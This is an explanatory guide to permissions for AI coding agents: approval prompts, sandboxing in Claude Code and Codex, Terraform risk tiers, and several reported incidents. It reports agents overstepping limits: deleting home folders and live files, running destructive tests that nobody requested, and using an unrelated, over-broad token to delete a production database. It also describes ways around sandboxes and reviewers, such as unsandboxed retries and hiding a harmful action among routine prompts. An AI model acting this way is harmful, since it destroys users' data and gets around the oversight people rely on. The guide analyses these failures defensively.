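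In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on each action separately let about 40% of the overreaching ones through. Another group first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid whole kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they let about 60% of the overreaching actions through, mostly by approving them when the agent asked.

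Records of ordinary use also suggest that people want fewer prompts, and asking about everything can lead them to turn off the prompts that matter. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 reports of damage in which actions had run without any prompt, and it attributes the choice to run without prompts partly to users facing hundreds of them per session.

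*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial products, including Codex, in late spring of that year. It found that they tended either to prompt the user frequently or to let another model decide in ways the user could hardly see or control.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts. These rates are only loosely comparable, because a user may reject a plan over a clumsy design, while most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Still, presenting a plan interrupts the developer only once and lets them correct the agent before it has done much.

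An approved plan can still leave questions that the agent needs to ask. In Claude Code, one of the options for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode. A plan to "tidy up the branches" is as vague as a request to do so, so the plan should name each branch the agent intends to delete. If the agent doesn't know the names yet, it should come back with them once it does.

A few well-placed checks during the work can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks and repaired their mistakes. The tasks took 13.54% less time when the agent paused for confirmation at points chosen by a mathematical model than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the pauses. An early mistake can spoil every later step, so catching it sooner leaves less to redo.

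### A worked example of when to ask

A simple calculation can help decide which operations deserve a prompt. It belongs to a family of models that weigh the cost of interrupting someone against the cost of a mistake. The rule is to ask when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, and d is the chance that the reviewer would notice. L is the loss that would remain after any recovery, including the time the recovery takes, and c is the loss caused by the interruption.

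The rule follows from comparing the expected loss of each choice. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, asking itself adds a loss of c, and a mistake still gets through if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when p × d × L is greater than c.

The figures in the table are invented. They show the minutes of work lost if an interruption takes one minute and the reviewer notices half of all mistakes.

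| Operation | p | L | p × d × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that Git can restore | 0.10 | 2 | 0.1 | Go ahead |
| Rebuild a development database from sample data | 0.05 | 20 | 0.5 | Go ahead |
| Delete a branch on the shared server that may hold a colleague's only copy of a week's work | 0.05 | 2,400 | 60 | Ask |

The agent is more likely to be wrong about the edit than about deleting the branch, but a wrong edit would set the work back two minutes and a wrong deletion forty hours. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would have it ask about the edit rather than the deletion, when it should do the reverse.

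Now suppose the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. Asking about the branch prevents an expected loss of 20.4 minutes if the question comes early in the session (d = 0.17), but only 6 minutes if it comes after 50 needless prompts (d = 0.05). An agent that asks only about the branch saves the developer 19.4 minutes on average, after subtracting the minute spent answering. One that asks all 51 questions takes up 51 minutes to prevent an expected loss of 6, leaving the developer 45 minutes worse off on average. Each needless prompt takes a minute to answer and also reduces the expected time saved by the branch question by about 17 seconds on average.

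*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect more fully and applies the model to 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests. Each request beyond that lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With the threshold set at 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, but only 42% did when the reviewer saw 64% of them, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

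The model assumes that reviewers get tired, so it can't prove that they do, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real people. It shows that more review can reduce safety if tiredness works roughly this way. An attacker could also exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many dull ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to get a harmful one approved 40% of the time if the agent asked about most routine steps.

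Even when attention is very low, at d = 0.05, the agent should ask about the branch under this rule, since 6 minutes is more than 1. But asking a tired person removes only a twentieth of the expected loss of 120 minutes. The agent can reduce the loss much more by finding out who uses the branch, which lowers p, or by saving a copy first, which lowers L.

Nobody can know these numbers exactly, and an agent may judge them badly. The agents in UnderSpecBench behaved almost as if L didn't matter. A team should therefore decide in advance which kinds of operation have a large L, such as deleting shared data, and require the agent to ask before doing them. The agent can use its own judgement for the rest.

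The rule also covers only the harm that mistakes could cause, so an agent should ask before an operation the user hasn't authorised, even when the likely loss is tiny.

### After a refusal, or when nobody can answer

A refusal, like a request, can be ambiguous. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking but continued the work another way, and he couldn't tell whether the new method respected what he had refused. Some users who refuse are rejecting only a particular command, while others object to what it would achieve. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools let users say which they mean.

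An agent should assume that a refusal covers the effect of an action, whichever method it uses. If a developer refuses to let it clear the staging database, it shouldn't clear the same database with a different script. It may still use a temporary database on her computer, because that leaves staging untouched. If every remaining method would have the effect she refused, the agent should tell her that it can't finish the task within that limit.

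Often nobody is there to answer, because the agent is running overnight or a script started it. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's "dontAsk" setting, the harness turns every approval prompt into a refusal. It also blocks the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions. In Codex, a user can instead set approvals to "never". OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that the reviewing agent then has nothing to review, because the first agent makes no requests.

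Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks if the user's instructions clearly depend on it. A developer who wants to confirm the target before a deletion should therefore say so in the request, even if she will be at her desk.

An agent working alone shouldn't treat silence as consent. It can finish any work that is reversible and clearly part of the task, and prepare the risky step without running it. For example, it can write out the command, list the exact branches it would delete and explain what it couldn't confirm. It should then leave the question where the developer will see it and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Before starting a change that would leave a system unusable if half-finished, it should check whether it will need approval.

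Waiting can cause damage, for example if a disk on a live server will fill up overnight. The people responsible for the server should decide beforehand which emergency steps the agent may take and whom it should wake. An agent without these instructions can alert someone, but it shouldn't delete files just because they look unimportant, even in an emergency.

When somebody replies, the harness should record what they approved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this practice on major agent platforms, where an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Before acting, the agent should also check that the facts in its question still hold. If it asks at midnight to clear the staging database and the developer approves at nine in the morning, but colleagues have added another thousand orders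 in the meantime, the agent needs to ask again.

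## Choosing commands that work inside a sandbox

An agent doesn't need to interrupt people as often if its commands can't do much harm. In a sandbox, the operating system blocks any action outside the boundary, whatever the model's reason for trying it. This also blocks useful commands that use more access than their task requires, so an agent gets more done if it writes commands that stay within the boundary.

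### How a sandbox handles one command

Suppose the developer is using Claude Code on Linux with its sandbox turned on, and the agent working on the failing test proposes `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness starts the command through bubblewrap, a Linux tool that gives a program a restricted view of the computer. On a Mac, the harness uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS.

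The sandbox's limits also apply to every program a command starts, which matters because one short command can set off a long chain of steps. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert points out that a person who approves `npm install` judges only that line, while the sandbox restricts everything that follows from it.

The tests read the project's code and write a report in the project folder, which the sandbox permits. One test then tries to save a file in the developer's home folder. The operating system blocks the write, and the test stops with an error such as "Read-only file system".

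Another test tries to download exchange rates from a website. A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to approved hosts. In Manual mode, the command waits while the developer decides whether to approve the website. In auto mode, the harness refuses the connection and names the website in the output. Claude can then rerun the command with that website listed, and the action classifier reviews the command and the website together.

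The sandbox also limits system privileges. Under bubblewrap, a program can't use `sudo`, the usual command for gaining administrator rights, to gain them. An optional filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Without such a block, a command might use Docker, which runs software in containers and often has administrator rights, to do things the command can't do itself.

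File and network limits depend on each other. An agent with an open network connection could send out any access token it can read. One that can write anywhere could plant a program that later runs outside the sandbox and connects to the network.

### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

The table compares the default limits on a developer's own computer. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, and the other column follows Anthropic's documentation as of October.

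| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at the start | On | Off until the user turns it on with `/sandbox` |
| Where commands can write | The project folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp` | The project folder, any folders the user has added and one temporary folder |
| Network | Off | No approved hosts, and each new one needs a decision |
| Read-only parts of the project | The whole `.git` folder and Codex's own settings | Git's hooks and settings, some editor and shell settings, and Claude Code's own settings |
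| Windows without a Linux layer | A Windows sandbox | No sandbox |

Codex recommends its read-only mode if the folder isn't under version control. If it is, Codex still needs approval to commit, because committing writes to the `.git` folder. Claude Code's sandbox allows commits and protects only the parts of `.git` that could run code later, such as hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically.

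Claude Code's sandbox may protect less than a developer assumes. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has enabled the `failIfUnavailable` setting. Sandboxed commands can also read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold tokens, unless the developer blocks access to those files. The sandbox covers only shell commands, while the tools that edit files and fetch web pages follow Claude Code's permission rules instead.

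### What makes a command sandbox-friendly

A command suited to a sandbox works only within the project directory, needs no administrator rights and uses only dependencies the project declares. It contacts only the services it needs, finishes without interactive input and is safe to repeat.

Both sandboxes let commands write in the project directory, and Git can often show what a command changed there. Temporary files can go in the temporary folder. In Claude Code, though, commands inside and outside the sandbox use different temporary folders by default, so a file that both kinds of command need should go in the project directory.

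With administrator rights, a mistake could damage the whole machine, including other users' accounts. Project work rarely requires these rights, and an installation that does require them would usually change something that other projects share.

A dependency is outside code that a project needs, and most projects list theirs in a file. If the agent installs something that isn't on the list, a test may pass on the developer's computer and fail on a colleague's. Adding the dependency to the list also puts it in the diff, where a reviewer can question it. This review is useful because an agent can get a package's name wrong, and the name it guesses may belong to somebody else's code.

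Every service a command contacts is another way for data to leave the sandbox and another reason the command might fail. A test that uses a saved table of exchange rates needs no connection, and its result won't change when the live rates do.

A command that prompts for confirmation, such as "Continue? (y/n)", may wait indefinitely because nobody is there to answer. The agent can often add an option that skips the prompt, but this also removes a safeguard. For example, `python manage.py flush --no-input` empties a database without a confirmation prompt. An agent should therefore check the command's target before using such an option.

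Commands need to be safe to repeat because agents often rerun them, especially in a sandbox. For example, a script might add a test customer and then fail because the sandbox blocks a network request. When the agent gets the host approved and reruns the script, the script will add a second customer unless it first checks for the existing one.

### Four rewrites and what they leave exposed

`npm install -g eslint` installs a code checker for every project on the computer, in a folder that the sandbox usually protects. `npm install --save-dev eslint` installs it in the project's folder and adds it to the project's list of dependencies. Other projects keep their own versions, and the checker is easy to remove. The installation still downloads code written by strangers, and some packages run scripts as they install. In Claude Code's sandbox, such a script can read token files elsewhere on the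 disk unless the developer has blocked access to those files. The sandbox also doesn't protect her if she later runs the installed program in her own terminal.

Many installation guides recommend a line such as `curl ADDRESS | sh`, which downloads a script and passes it straight to the shell. Nobody can read the script before it runs, and if the connection breaks, part of it may already have run. The agent should save the script as a file in the project, where the developer can also inspect it, and read it before running it. But a careful reader can still miss a harmful line, the script may download more code once it starts, and its text may contain instructions planted for the agent to follow.

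Suppose a settings file points `pytest`, a program that runs Python tests, at the live database. If the project reads its database address from the `DATABASE_URL` variable, the agent can run `DATABASE_URL=sqlite:///tmp/test.db pytest` instead. SQLite keeps a whole database in one file, so this command needs no network, and the agent can delete the file afterwards. In Claude Code, a command that begins by setting a variable may still need approval, because a variable can change which program runs. A separate settings file for tests avoids the extra prompt. Changing the database address doesn't stop the tests from using other live services, such as one that sends email. SQLite also behaves differently from larger database programs, so a passing test is weaker evidence that the code will work in production.

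The deletion `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"` removes whatever folder the variable names. The agent should first resolve that name to a full path, following any links, and refuse to delete anything outside the place it expects:

```
root=$(pwd -P)
target=$(realpath -- "$BUILD_DIR")
case "$target" in
  "$root"/build/*) rm -r -- "$target" ;;
  *) echo "Not deleting: $target" ;;
esac
```

This version deletes only a file or folder inside the project's `build` folder. If the variable is blank or points to the home folder, the script prints a message and deletes nothing. It can't check whether anyone needs the files in `build`, and another program could replace the folder between the check and the deletion.

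A check also helps only if the deletion uses the path that passed it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a failure of this kind. Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary folders. Claude tested the script's safety check on his home folder, and the check correctly marked it as dangerous. The test's own clean-up step then used the same variable name, which led it to delete the home folder. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other records.

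The shell can change a name in a command before the deletion program receives it. Docker, which sells sandboxing products, recounts a 2025 report in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf ~` to remove a folder named `~` that it had created by mistake. The shell replaces an unquoted `~` with the path to the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead. Running `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the stray folder.

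### The Codex file deletions of July 2026

In the week of 14 July 2026, several developers reported that Codex had deleted their data while running GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case Vaughan collected, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, said Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that he hadn't requested. Integration tests check how the parts of a program work together, often using a database.

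Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions in a public post on 16 July, quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most often happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or auto-review turned on. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then, in what Sottiaux called an honest mistake, deleted the real `$HOME`.

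`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs read when they start, and it holds the address of the user's personal folder. Many programs keep settings and temporary files there, so pointing `HOME` at an empty folder for one test is a reasonable way to keep that test from disturbing the real one. The danger comes during the clean-up. A made-up pair of commands shows how it can go wrong:

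```
HOME=$(mktemp -d) npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates a temporary folder and sets `HOME` to it only while `npm test` runs. On the second line, `HOME` again refers to the developer's personal folder, which the command deletes. A new variable called `TEST_HOME` would have avoided this because it has no earlier value to return to.

Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's loss better than it fits Lemos's. Confusion over a home folder doesn't explain why an agent would run destructive tests on a live database. That looks more like overeager behaviour, which OpenAI's system card had already found more often in Sol than in its predecessor.

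In July, OpenAI announced its first fixes for accidental file deletions. According to the statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, the company was changing the standing instructions that Codex gives the model, steering more users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards to the harness. Sottiaux said the deletions happened "extremely rarely" and promised a detailed post-mortem.

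Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletions and gave the model further safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported the repair on 20 August. Both are short news summaries, so these details are less certain than Sottiaux's own words.

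Codex's default sandbox would have prevented most of the damage to home folders, because commands in it can write only to the project and temporary folders. But if the project was inside the home folder, as projects often are, the same deletion could still have removed its working files. The developer's committed work would have survived, because the `.git` folder is read-only.

Vaughan writes that none of the reported deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or its approval prompts. That supports using both, but it is a commentator's reading of a few public complaints. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user sarcastically thanks Codex for its "great" sandbox after a command deleted folders next to the intended one. The command had put a path containing spaces inside a second pair of quotation marks, which can make Windows misread the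 path. It is unclear from the complaint alone whether the sandbox was on.

### The Windows links that led to live files

In a September 2026 case, Claude Code deleted 48,218 live files, although the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the links from the test copy to his working files were junctions, a type of Windows folder link. His Reddit post has since disappeared, and the fullest accounts are two news articles, one of which draws on an archived copy of the post.

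The agent was supposed to rebuild the test copy with an existing script, `build_mirror.py`. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, that script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear the old copy first. The new script included a check to spare linked folders, but the check covered only one level, and the script deleted what it found in folders nested below. It removed about 55,550 files in all.

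Git couldn't restore the missing files because the script had also emptied the parts of the `.git` folder that hold file contents and history. The index, Git's list of files, survived, so Git could still identify thousands of missing files. The developer had no copy on GitHub or a similar service and acknowledged that he should have been using one.

Claude Code's own sandbox wouldn't have helped him if he was running Claude Code directly on Windows, where the sandbox isn't available. On a system that supports it, he would still have had to keep the originals outside the project folder, because a sandboxed command can delete anything in a folder it can write to. Anthropic suggests containers and virtual machines for Windows users. If he had given a container only the test copy, the links couldn't have reached the originals.

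The agent could also have avoided the deletion by building the new copy in an empty folder and leaving the old one in place. This would have used more disk space, but a mistake in the new script couldn't have reached the live files through the old links. If the agent has to delete a folder, it should first search every level of it for links and remove each link without following it.

### When a command fails at the boundary

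However carefully an agent writes its commands, some will hit the boundary. It should then report what the sandbox blocked and request the narrowest access that would let the work continue. For a failed installation, the report might read:

> `npm install` stopped because the sandbox doesn't allow connections to the npm package registry. I need access to that host, for this command only, to install the date library already listed in the project. Until then I can't run the delivery-date test, but I can check the calculation by reading the code.

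An agent first needs to recognise when the sandbox has blocked a connection. An error such as "Could not resolve host" looks like a network fault, and an agent that misreads it may spend an hour repairing network settings that work. Claude Code names the blocked host in the output when it can. Some programs, including most database clients, ignore the sandbox's proxy, so they fail even when the developer has approved the host.

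Both products allow narrow exceptions. If a command needs to write to another folder, the developer can add that folder to the list of writable locations. In Claude Code's auto mode, a command can include its own list of hosts, which are accessible only while it runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends extending access folder by folder, or allowing commands with a given prefix, before turning to full access.

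Claude Code also lets Claude retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. The command then runs with all the developer's access, which is much broader than approving a host. In Manual mode the developer sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed", and in auto mode the classifier allows or blocks the retry. But if she has already allowed every command that starts with `curl`, that permission also covers `curl` retries outside the sandbox, so she gets no prompt. Retries also normally run without a prompt when permission checks are bypassed. A team can turn retries off by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`.

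When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent doesn't always have to request access. It can try another method if the new command avoids the blocked effect, but not if it achieves that effect by another route. The same test applies when a person refuses a request. If a global package installation fails, installing the package in the project is a good response because it doesn't need the access that the sandbox denied. If the sandbox blocks the agent from sending a file to one website, sending it through an approved website bypasses the boundary, since the data still leaves the computer. Writing a script that will run later outside the sandbox also bypasses the boundary.

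### The objection that sandboxes obstruct real work

Developers have good reason to complain that sandboxes get in the way. Anthropic says Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and `terraform`, a tool for managing servers, may fail to make secure connections on a Mac. Also on a Mac, sandboxed Git can't reach a shared repository over SSH, a common way of logging in to remote machines. On Linux, a sandboxed test can't by default connect to a database already running on the same computer. A developer who keeps running into these problems may well give the agent full access.

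Some sandbox problems have simple fixes. The test runner `jest` can hang because of Watchman, a file-watching program, and `jest --no-watchman` solves that. Git can use HTTPS instead of SSH. On Linux, the agent can start a temporary database in the same command as the tests so that the tests can reach it. For Docker, the developer can exempt one kind of command, such as `docker compose`, from the sandbox. But an exempt command runs with the developer's full access, and an agent that can edit the file `docker compose` reads can change what the command does. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine takes more effort to set up but may need fewer exemptions.

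The interruptions a sandbox causes also have to be weighed against those it prevents. In Claude Code's auto-allow setting, most sandboxed commands run without an approval prompt, even in Manual mode. OpenAI requires its own Codex users to keep the sandbox on, and it approves in advance the network addresses it expects them to need, so only unfamiliar ones require a decision. This shows that a large software company considers the arrangement workable, though OpenAI gives no figures for how much time its engineers lose to blocked commands. The case for working outside the sandbox is strongest for tools that manage containers or remote systems, since much of their work happens outside it.

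### What a permitted connection can still destroy

A sandbox on the developer's computer can't protect data held elsewhere. Once she approves a host, the proxy passes on requests both to read from a database there and to delete it, because by default it checks only the host's name and doesn't decrypt the connection. The reported loss of PocketOS's production database was a remote deletion of this kind.

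The damage an agent can do depends on what its credentials permit. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes that code written by an agent can use the files, credentials and network available in its environment. Willison's *How we contain Claude across products* quotes Anthropic's argument that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox if they never enter it. Claude Code can keep a real token out of the sandbox by giving the command a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the token only when a request goes to an approved host.

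The placeholder prevents theft of the real token but not its misuse. If the real token allows its holder to delete a database, a command with the placeholder can delete it too, because the proxy supplies the real token as the request goes out. To prevent that, the team has to limit the token's permissions at the service, for example by issuing a token that can read the database but not change it.

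## Separating low-risk from high-risk infrastructure changes

An agent with a token for a cloud account can resize servers, open a network to the public or delete a database, often with one command. Most infrastructure changes are routine, but a few can ruin a business. A team can sort changes by what they could destroy or expose, and give the agent less autonomy as the possible damage grows. The team can't leave this sorting to the agent, because the agents tested in UnderSpecBench were hardly more cautious on shared or production systems than on other systems.

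### How Terraform changes infrastructure

Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool then creates, changes or deletes the real ones to match. This is infrastructure as code, and Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is a widely used tool for it. The text files form the configuration. An entry for a test server might look like this:

```
resource "aws_instance" "test" {
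  ami           = "ami-0abc12345"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
}
```

The first line declares a server on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and names it `test` within the project. The other settings give the server's size and the disk image it starts from. Terraform calls each such object a resource.

A cloud account may contain hundreds of servers, so Terraform needs a record of which one is `test`. It keeps this record in a state file, which maps each resource in the configuration to a real object. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform can't work without this file. By default, Terraform stores the file in the project folder on one computer, but HashiCorp recommends storing it remotely because a local copy is easy to lose. If the file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the configuration as new, without searching the account for matching servers.

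`terraform plan` is a dry run. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the objects it manages, compares them with the configuration and lists the actions that would make the two match. `terraform apply` carries out those actions. Without a saved plan file, it makes a new plan and asks for approval before acting, unless `-auto-approve` is set.

An agent can also save a plan to a file and apply it after a person approves the plan. Terraform then performs only the changes in that plan, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, and rejects the file if the state has changed since the plan was made. The file may contain passwords in plain text, so the agent shouldn't commit it to the repository.

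### How a replacement can hide a deletion

A plan marks each resource with a symbol for what Terraform will do to it.

| Symbol | Action | When Terraform proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | Create | The configuration lists a resource that the state doesn't |
| `~` | Update in place | A setting differs, and the cloud service can change it on the existing object |
| `-/+` | Replace | A setting differs, and the cloud service can't change it on the existing object |
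| `-` | Destroy | The state lists a resource that the configuration doesn't |

When Terraform replaces a resource, it deletes the old one and creates a new one. This matters little for a server that holds no data, because the new server does the same job. A replacement database, however, has the same name and settings as the old one but none of its rows. Terraform compares settings, not contents, so its plan doesn't list the lost data.

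A change that triggers a replacement can look harmless, or even like an improvement. For example, AWS does not allow disk encryption to be turned on for an existing database. So if an agent changes `storage_encrypted` from `false` to `true`, the plan shows that the database "must be replaced" and marks the setting with "forces replacement". Whether a final copy of the data survives depends on other settings.

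When Terraform replaces an object, by default it deletes the old one before creating the new one. The option `create_before_destroy` reverses the order, which can shorten an interruption but doesn't copy any data. It can also leave you with neither object. HashiCorp's *google_storage_bucket_object Destroys But Does Not Recreate* describes a case in which Terraform uploaded a new version of a file under the old name and then deleted the file with that name, which removed the new version.

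The quickest way to spot a risky change is to check the summary line at the end of a plan, such as "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". A replacement counts as both an addition and a destruction, so any destroy count above zero needs a closer look. A harness can also read the plan in machine-readable form and stop whenever it contains a deletion. It shouldn't rely on the exit code from `-detailed-exitcode`, which is 2 whether the plan adds a label or deletes a database.

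### Three tiers of change

The following scheme is a synthesis of vendors' guidance and lessons from incidents, not an official standard.

| Tier | Tests for the change | What the agent may do alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated and disposable | Nobody else would notice if it went wrong, the system holds no data anyone needs, and a script can rebuild it | Plan, apply and destroy, within a spending limit | Sets the limit |
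| 2. Shared but recoverable | Colleagues might notice but customers wouldn't, and there is a known way to restore the earlier state | Write the change and save a plan | Approves the saved plan, which the agent then applies |
| 3. Live, access-controlling or destructive | Customers might notice, or the change alters who can reach something, or it destroys data or anything else a script can't rebuild | Write the change and make a plan, using credentials that can't alter the live system | Reviews the plan with a colleague and runs it |

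Any one of the tests in the last row puts a change in tier 3. A plan with several changes takes the tier of its riskiest change. When the agent can't tell whether a change passes a test, it should assume that it doesn't. Deleting something isn't enough to put a change in tier 3, since an agent that creates a temporary server should delete it afterwards.

HashiCorp's official guidance supports parts of this scheme. It suggests `terraform destroy` for development environments that are no longer needed after the work is finished, which fits tier 1. It also advises checking the final plan before applying it, because someone may have changed the system since an earlier plan. For objects that are hard to reproduce, such as databases, the *lifecycle reference* describes the `prevent_destroy` setting, which makes Terraform reject any plan that would delete them.

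That guidance is for all Terraform users and doesn't cover how much an agent may do alone. HashiCorp also advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly, because it blocks some legitimate changes and stops `terraform destroy` from working. That is a fair reason to leave the setting off temporary systems, but it is best suited to a live database.

### One request, four changes

Suppose auditors will visit the developer's company on Monday. She asks the agent to label the invoice storage with its owner, give her test server more memory, let the auditors reach the reporting service and encrypt the orders database. The agent edits the configuration and makes a plan. Shortened, and with invented names, it reads:

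```
  ~ invoice storage    owner: none -> "finance"
  ~ test server        size: "t3.small" -> "t3.large"
  ~ reporting access   allowed from: "10.0.0.0/16" -> "0.0.0.0/0"
-/+ orders database    storage_encrypted: false -> true  # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 3 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The label change is in tier 2, provided that no other program uses the label. Some backup systems choose what to copy by label, so the agent needs to check whether any rely on this one. Resizing the test server is in tier 1 because only the developer uses it. The plan lists the resize as an update in place, but AWS has to stop and restart the server, so the change would belong in tier 2 if five teams shared it.

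The access rule belongs in tier 3. Its new value, `0.0.0.0/0`, admits every address on the internet, but she asked to admit only the auditors. The agent should replace it with the auditors' own addresses and suggest a date for removing them. The database change is also in tier 3, but the agent shouldn't ask her to approve this plan, because it would delete the orders she wanted encrypted. The data has to move to an encrypted copy, which needs a migration and a tested rollback.

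Each edit should have its own branch and plan, beginning with the test server resize. Because that plan should contain only one small change, it is also an easy way to check that the agent has the right state file and account. If the plan lists anything else, the agent should stop. The label comes next, after the developer approves it. She then applies the corrected access rule herself, because the auditors need it by Monday. The database migration comes last because it takes the most preparation and nothing else depends on it.

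Approving all four changes together would be unsafe even if the developer read them carefully, because she would recognise three as things she asked for and the fourth looks like another. She also can't stop halfway, because Terraform works on up to ten objects at once by default and doesn't undo finished changes when a later one fails. Reverting the whole edit because the access rule was too wide could cause a second loss. The encryption setting would go back to `false`, and Terraform would plan to replace the new database, which would delete any orders placed since.

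Terraform's `-target` option limits a plan to chosen resources, but HashiCorp reserves it for exceptional cases because routine use lets the configuration and the real system drift apart. HashiCorp recommends splitting a large configuration into smaller ones that people can apply independently. Splitting also lets an agent work on a test server with a token that can't access an orders database, which is hard to arrange while one state file covers both.

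### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

DataTalks.Club runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live system behind its course platform, including two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, gives a detailed account, and he added to it in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

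He was moving a second website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform configuration that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it.

A user was running Claude Code on a new laptop with permission checks bypassed. He thought his Terraform state file was in online storage, but it was still on his old laptop. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything again, and the plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent started applying the plan while he was still taking this in, and it had created some duplicates by the time he stopped it.

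Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the Terraform folder from his old laptop, including the state file, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

Some of the duplicates were awkward to delete one by one. The agent said it would use `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. But the command deletes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the production system. By about eleven o'clock, the command had deleted the database, the network and the servers.

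The nightly backups had disappeared with the database, which Grigorev hadn't expected. AWS lets whoever deletes a database choose whether to keep its automated backups. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* points out that Terraform deletes them by default.

He paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and an engineer found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his own account. AWS restored the database, which included a table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that support staff might be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days. That is a good reason to call them quickly, but it doesn't replace having backups.

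Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but the destroy command could delete the original system only because the state file had been restored. Keeping state files in shared storage prevents the duplicates, but preventing the deletion requires somebody to check what a destroy command covers.

Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude. He allowed the command, and the agent had given him good advice at the start. But the agent had unpacked the archive and could have listed the contents of the state file before running `terraform destroy`. A saved destroy plan would have shown both of them the production database by name. Requiring Grigorev's approval did not prevent the mistake because he shared the agent's false belief.

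### How PocketOS lost its database, and got it back

The PocketOS deletion happened two months later, on 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, part of the code editor Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

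The agent searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed any action in the account. The agent sent one request to Railway, which had no confirmation step for deletions made this way. The request deleted the volume, which held the production database, along with its backups. Crane says the whole incident took nine seconds.

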